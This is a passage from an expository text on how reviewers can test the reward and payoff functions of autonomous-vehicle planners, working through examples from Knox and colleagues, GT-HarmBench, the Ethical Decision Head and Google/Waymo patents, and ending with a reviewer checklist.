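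The way designers choose rewards makes the problem worse. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward function had adjusted it by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way reflects how well a particular program learned in a particular simulator, and may have little connection with how bad a crash is.

Even with sensible costs, a payoff function can rank driving a dangerous vehicle above staying at home, because the check compares driving with not driving. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers might express every consequence in money. Suppose a ten-mile trip is worth $20 to the passenger, and a death costs the $11.3 million that Blincoe and colleagues assign to it. If deaths were the only harm, driving and staying at home would have equal payoffs at one death per 565,000 trips, or 5.65 million miles. By Goodall's figures,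 the American average was one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles. Driving would therefore have the higher payoff even in a vehicle eleven times as deadly as the average one, because a trip is worth much more to people than the usual risk costs them. A reviewer who wants the vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver has to compare it with a human-driven trip.

The method also works for outcomes unrelated to crashes. Knox and colleagues tried measuring progress by the share of the route the vehicle has completed. Halfway then scores 0.5, so a service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would prefer the second service for their own commutes. The order of the three outcomes may well be right, but the payoff for being left halfway is too high, an error that can only be found by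 comparing that outcome with a gamble.

### Keeping the order and redrawing the numbers

Working out gambles takes the payoff numbers as given. A reviewer who also wants to know how much the model's decisions depend on those numbers can use the invariance test described earlier, which changes the payoffs but keeps their order. A computer can repeat the test thousands of times with different payoffs.

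*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the method in an unrelated field. The benchmark tests how language models choose in 1,535 scenarios, each a two-player game with two actions per player. Another language model invented the payoffs, on a scale from −10 to 10. The main score is the share of cases in which the models' choices produce the highest total payoff. Because this score adds up payoffs, the results might just reflect the particular numbers chosen for the payoffs.

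Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs of every scenario 1,000 times, keeping their order, and recalculated the best outcome each time. The models' choices stayed the same. The best outcome never changed in five of the six classes of game, but in the sixth, Chicken, it changed in 67% of the draws.

Four of the classes are stable because an outcome that is better for each player has a higher total whatever the numbers are, as long as their order stays the same. In a coordination game, for example, both players do better if their choices match than if they don't, so matching gives the higher total.

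In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, which outcome has the highest total payoff can depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If both players cooperate, each gets *R*. If one takes advantage of the other, the first gets *T* and the second gets *S*. Cooperation has the higher total only if 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*. Suppose the four possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In both games *T* is 3 and *R* is 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, being taken advantage of is the worst outcome, so *S* is 0 and cooperation has the higher total, 4 to 3. In Chicken, the worst outcome is the crash when neither player gives way, so *S* is 1 and both totals are 4.

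With the invented payoffs, about a third of the Chicken scenarios are exact ties, and most of the others are close to one. Almost any redraw of the payoffs breaks an exact tie, so the ties can account for about half of the changes. The models' average score fell by 8 points under the redrawn payoffs, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking, so the comparison between models is much more reliable than the scores.

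The result for the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. All the original scenarios had 2*R* greater than *T* + *S*, which guarantees that cooperation is best, and Cobben and colleagues kept only redrawn payoffs that also met this condition. Payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0 have the same order as 3, 2, 1 and 0, but they fail the condition. The two players get a total of 6 if both cooperate and 7 if only one does. The redraws therefore show that the conclusion holds under any change to the payoffs that keeps 2*R* greater than *T* + *S*.

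They also applied each change to both players at once, which assumes that the two players' payoffs are on the same scale. In one class of game, Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one, so the two best outcomes might give them 3 and 2, or 2 and 3. Both outcomes total 5. If only the second player's 3 became a 4, the second outcome would have the higher total, even though her preference between the two would not have changed.

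A reviewer of a vehicle can run the planner on recorded traffic, redraw one agent's payoffs while keeping their order, and list the situations in which the vehicle chooses a different manoeuvre. The list is more useful than the percentage of situations that change, which depends on how she draws the numbers. If the vehicle brakes for a child under every draw, nobody needs to argue about the exact payoffs in that case. If it brakes under only some draws, the designer should be able to say where the original numbers came from. Extreme numbers test whether size can matter at all. To test whether it matters given what people actually disagree about, it helps to draw from a realistic range as well, such as the 40% variation that Blincoe and colleagues used for the value of a statistical life.

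### When a penalty of 100 is not enough

Papers sometimes claim that a payoff function rules out some behaviour. A reviewer can turn such a claim into an inequality and look for numbers that violate it.

The Ethical Decision Head is a recent example. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed it to take over from a vehicle's normal software when braking can't prevent a collision. It then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. During training, the reward for each choice is

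0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward + *λ* × explicit reward.

The base reward covers basic safety constraints. For the learned reward, people saw pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical, and the logistic random-choice model turned their answers into numbers. The explicit reward encodes a moral theory directly. In its Kantian version, it is −100 if the vehicle swerves and injures a pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. The switch *λ* is either 0 (the default) or 1.

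Mbrice and colleagues write that the −100 is large enough to ensure that the forbidden manoeuvre is "never selected by the policy under any weighting configuration". The arithmetic doesn't support this. They limit the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so with a weight of 0.7 it can favour one manoeuvre over another by at most 4.2. The effect of the penalty then depends on the settings:

| Setting | Penalty for swerving | Can the other rewards outweigh it? |
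|---|---|---|
| Default, *λ* = 0 | 0 | There is nothing to outweigh |
| *λ* = 1, injury certain | −100 | Only if the base reward favours swerving by more than about 319 |
| *λ* = 1, injury certain, weight on learned reward above 16.7 | −100 | Yes, the learned reward alone can |
| *λ* = 1, 1% chance of injury | −1 | Yes, if the learned reward favours swerving by more than 1.43 |

The penalty has no effect under the default weighting. With the penalty switched on and the usual weights, the claim probably holds when an injury is certain, although Mbrice and colleagues don't state a range for the base reward. It fails when injury is only possible, because an agent that maximises expected reward would accept up to a 4.2% chance of injuring a pedestrian if the learned reward favoured swerving strongly enough. This problem is common when a large weight is used as an absolute rule.

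The published formula fits either a definite count or an expected number of injured pedestrians, and the two would produce very different driving. The formula applies the penalty when the number injured is above zero. The scenarios contain definite numbers of pedestrians, but on a road the software would have to predict them. If it entered an expected number, such as 0.01, the full penalty would apply to a one-in-a-million risk as well as a 1% risk, and the vehicle would hardly ever swerve.

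The penalty doesn't quite match its moral description either. Mbrice and colleagues say it forbids using a pedestrian as a means, by deliberately driving through one person to spare others. But the formula penalises any swerve that injures somebody, even if the injury is an unwanted side effect. It gives no penalty for staying on course, however many people are in the way.

The weights of 0.3 on the base reward and 0.7 on the learned reward need the same scrutiny. Mbrice and colleagues say these weights make human preferences the dominant signal, but that also depends on how widely each reward varies. If two manoeuvres differ by more than 14 in base reward, 0.3 times that difference exceeds the 4.2 that the learned reward can contribute. The researchers also rescale the learned reward to a standard spread before combining the two, which changes how it trades off against the base reward. A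 set of scenarios in which people saw only slight moral differences would then have as much influence as one in which they saw enormous differences.

### What the trained agent did

Mbrice and colleagues trained the agent on 160 of 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Under the Kantian framework, staying on course was always correct, and the agent learned to do it. They treat this result only as a check that the training worked. Under the utilitarian framework, the correct answer was the manoeuvre that injured the fewest pedestrians. The agent trained with human feedback chose it in 42.5% of the test scenarios, while training without human feedback reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%.

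The first figure is worse than it seems. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so an agent that always swerved left would have scored about 50%, but the trained agent never swerved left. The second figure can't be a score on the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. It may be an average or come from a different set of scenarios, so the gap between the two results is hard to interpret.

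Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference. They may be right, but they acknowledge that these people were two students. A preference for inaction also doesn't explain why the agent was willing to swerve right but never left. They describe the learned reward as overfitting to noise in the feedback, which would be a simpler explanation. Checking whether the learned reward predicts the two students' answers to new pairs would help decide between these explanations. If it doesn't, we can infer little about anybody's ethics from the agent's behaviour.

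### What outsiders can see

Reviewers of academic work can usually obtain the payoff function, though they may have to ask for it. Only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues examined closely thoroughly described its rewards, discounting, time steps and the conditions that end a trip. For a commercial vehicle, the only public record may be a patent.

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent granted to Google, describes a vehicle that moves to see better, for example by changing lanes for a clearer view of a traffic light. For each bad event that could follow, the vehicle multiplies the event's "risk magnitude" by its probability to get a penalty. It then subtracts the total of these penalties from the value of the expected information. In one version, it makes the move if the result is above a threshold. Goodall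 proposes a similar calculation for choosing between crashes, and calls the severity assigned to each outcome the most morally difficult part.

The patent's claims define the calculation without fixing any magnitudes, but a reviewer can use invented numbers to work out which questions to ask. Suppose the clearer view is worth 2 and hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 10,000. With a threshold of zero, the vehicle would accept up to a one-in-5,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to get the view. The patent also mentions annoying a passenger as a possible bad consequence. If that had a magnitude of 1, the vehicle would treat a certainty of annoying a passenger as equal to a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. A designer who chose each magnitude separately might never notice these trade-offs.

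The list of events and the threshold could change the result even if the relative magnitudes stay the same. If the list includes both "accident" and "collision with a truck", the sum counts the same crash twice. The threshold also has to match the scale of the numbers. With a threshold of 1, a move that scores 0.5 fails, but if the designer multiplies every value and magnitude by ten, the move scores 5 and passes unless she also multiplies the threshold by ten.

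Teller and Lombrozo (2022) obtained another patent with the same title, this time for Waymo. Neither patent shows that any vehicle on the road uses this calculation. The examples in the 2014 patent are "not meant to be limiting", so even a table of example magnitudes wouldn't show which values a company used in its cars. An outsider can check the form of such a function but needs the company's own numbers to find out which risks the company accepts.

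### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has the numbers can work in this order. The early steps take little effort, and if the payoff function fails one of them, the later steps are pointless.

1. Write out the whole function, including the units and range of every term, the default settings, any time limit and any discounting of later rewards.
2. Score a few complete trips that everyone would rank the same way, such as a safe arrival, a parked car and a crash. If the order is wrong, send the function back.
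3. For each serious harm, calculate the largest chance of it that the function accepts to avoid a delay or a minor cost. Compare this with a limit that somebody set before seeing the result, and with the risk from a human driver.
4. Redraw the payoffs in the same order, one agent at a time, and list the decisions that change. Ask for the evidence behind the gaps that those decisions depend on.
5. Turn every guarantee into an inequality. Try it with the default settings, with the largest weights allowed and with harms that are unlikely but possible.
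6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 whenever someone changes a weight, a unit or the set of training scenarios.
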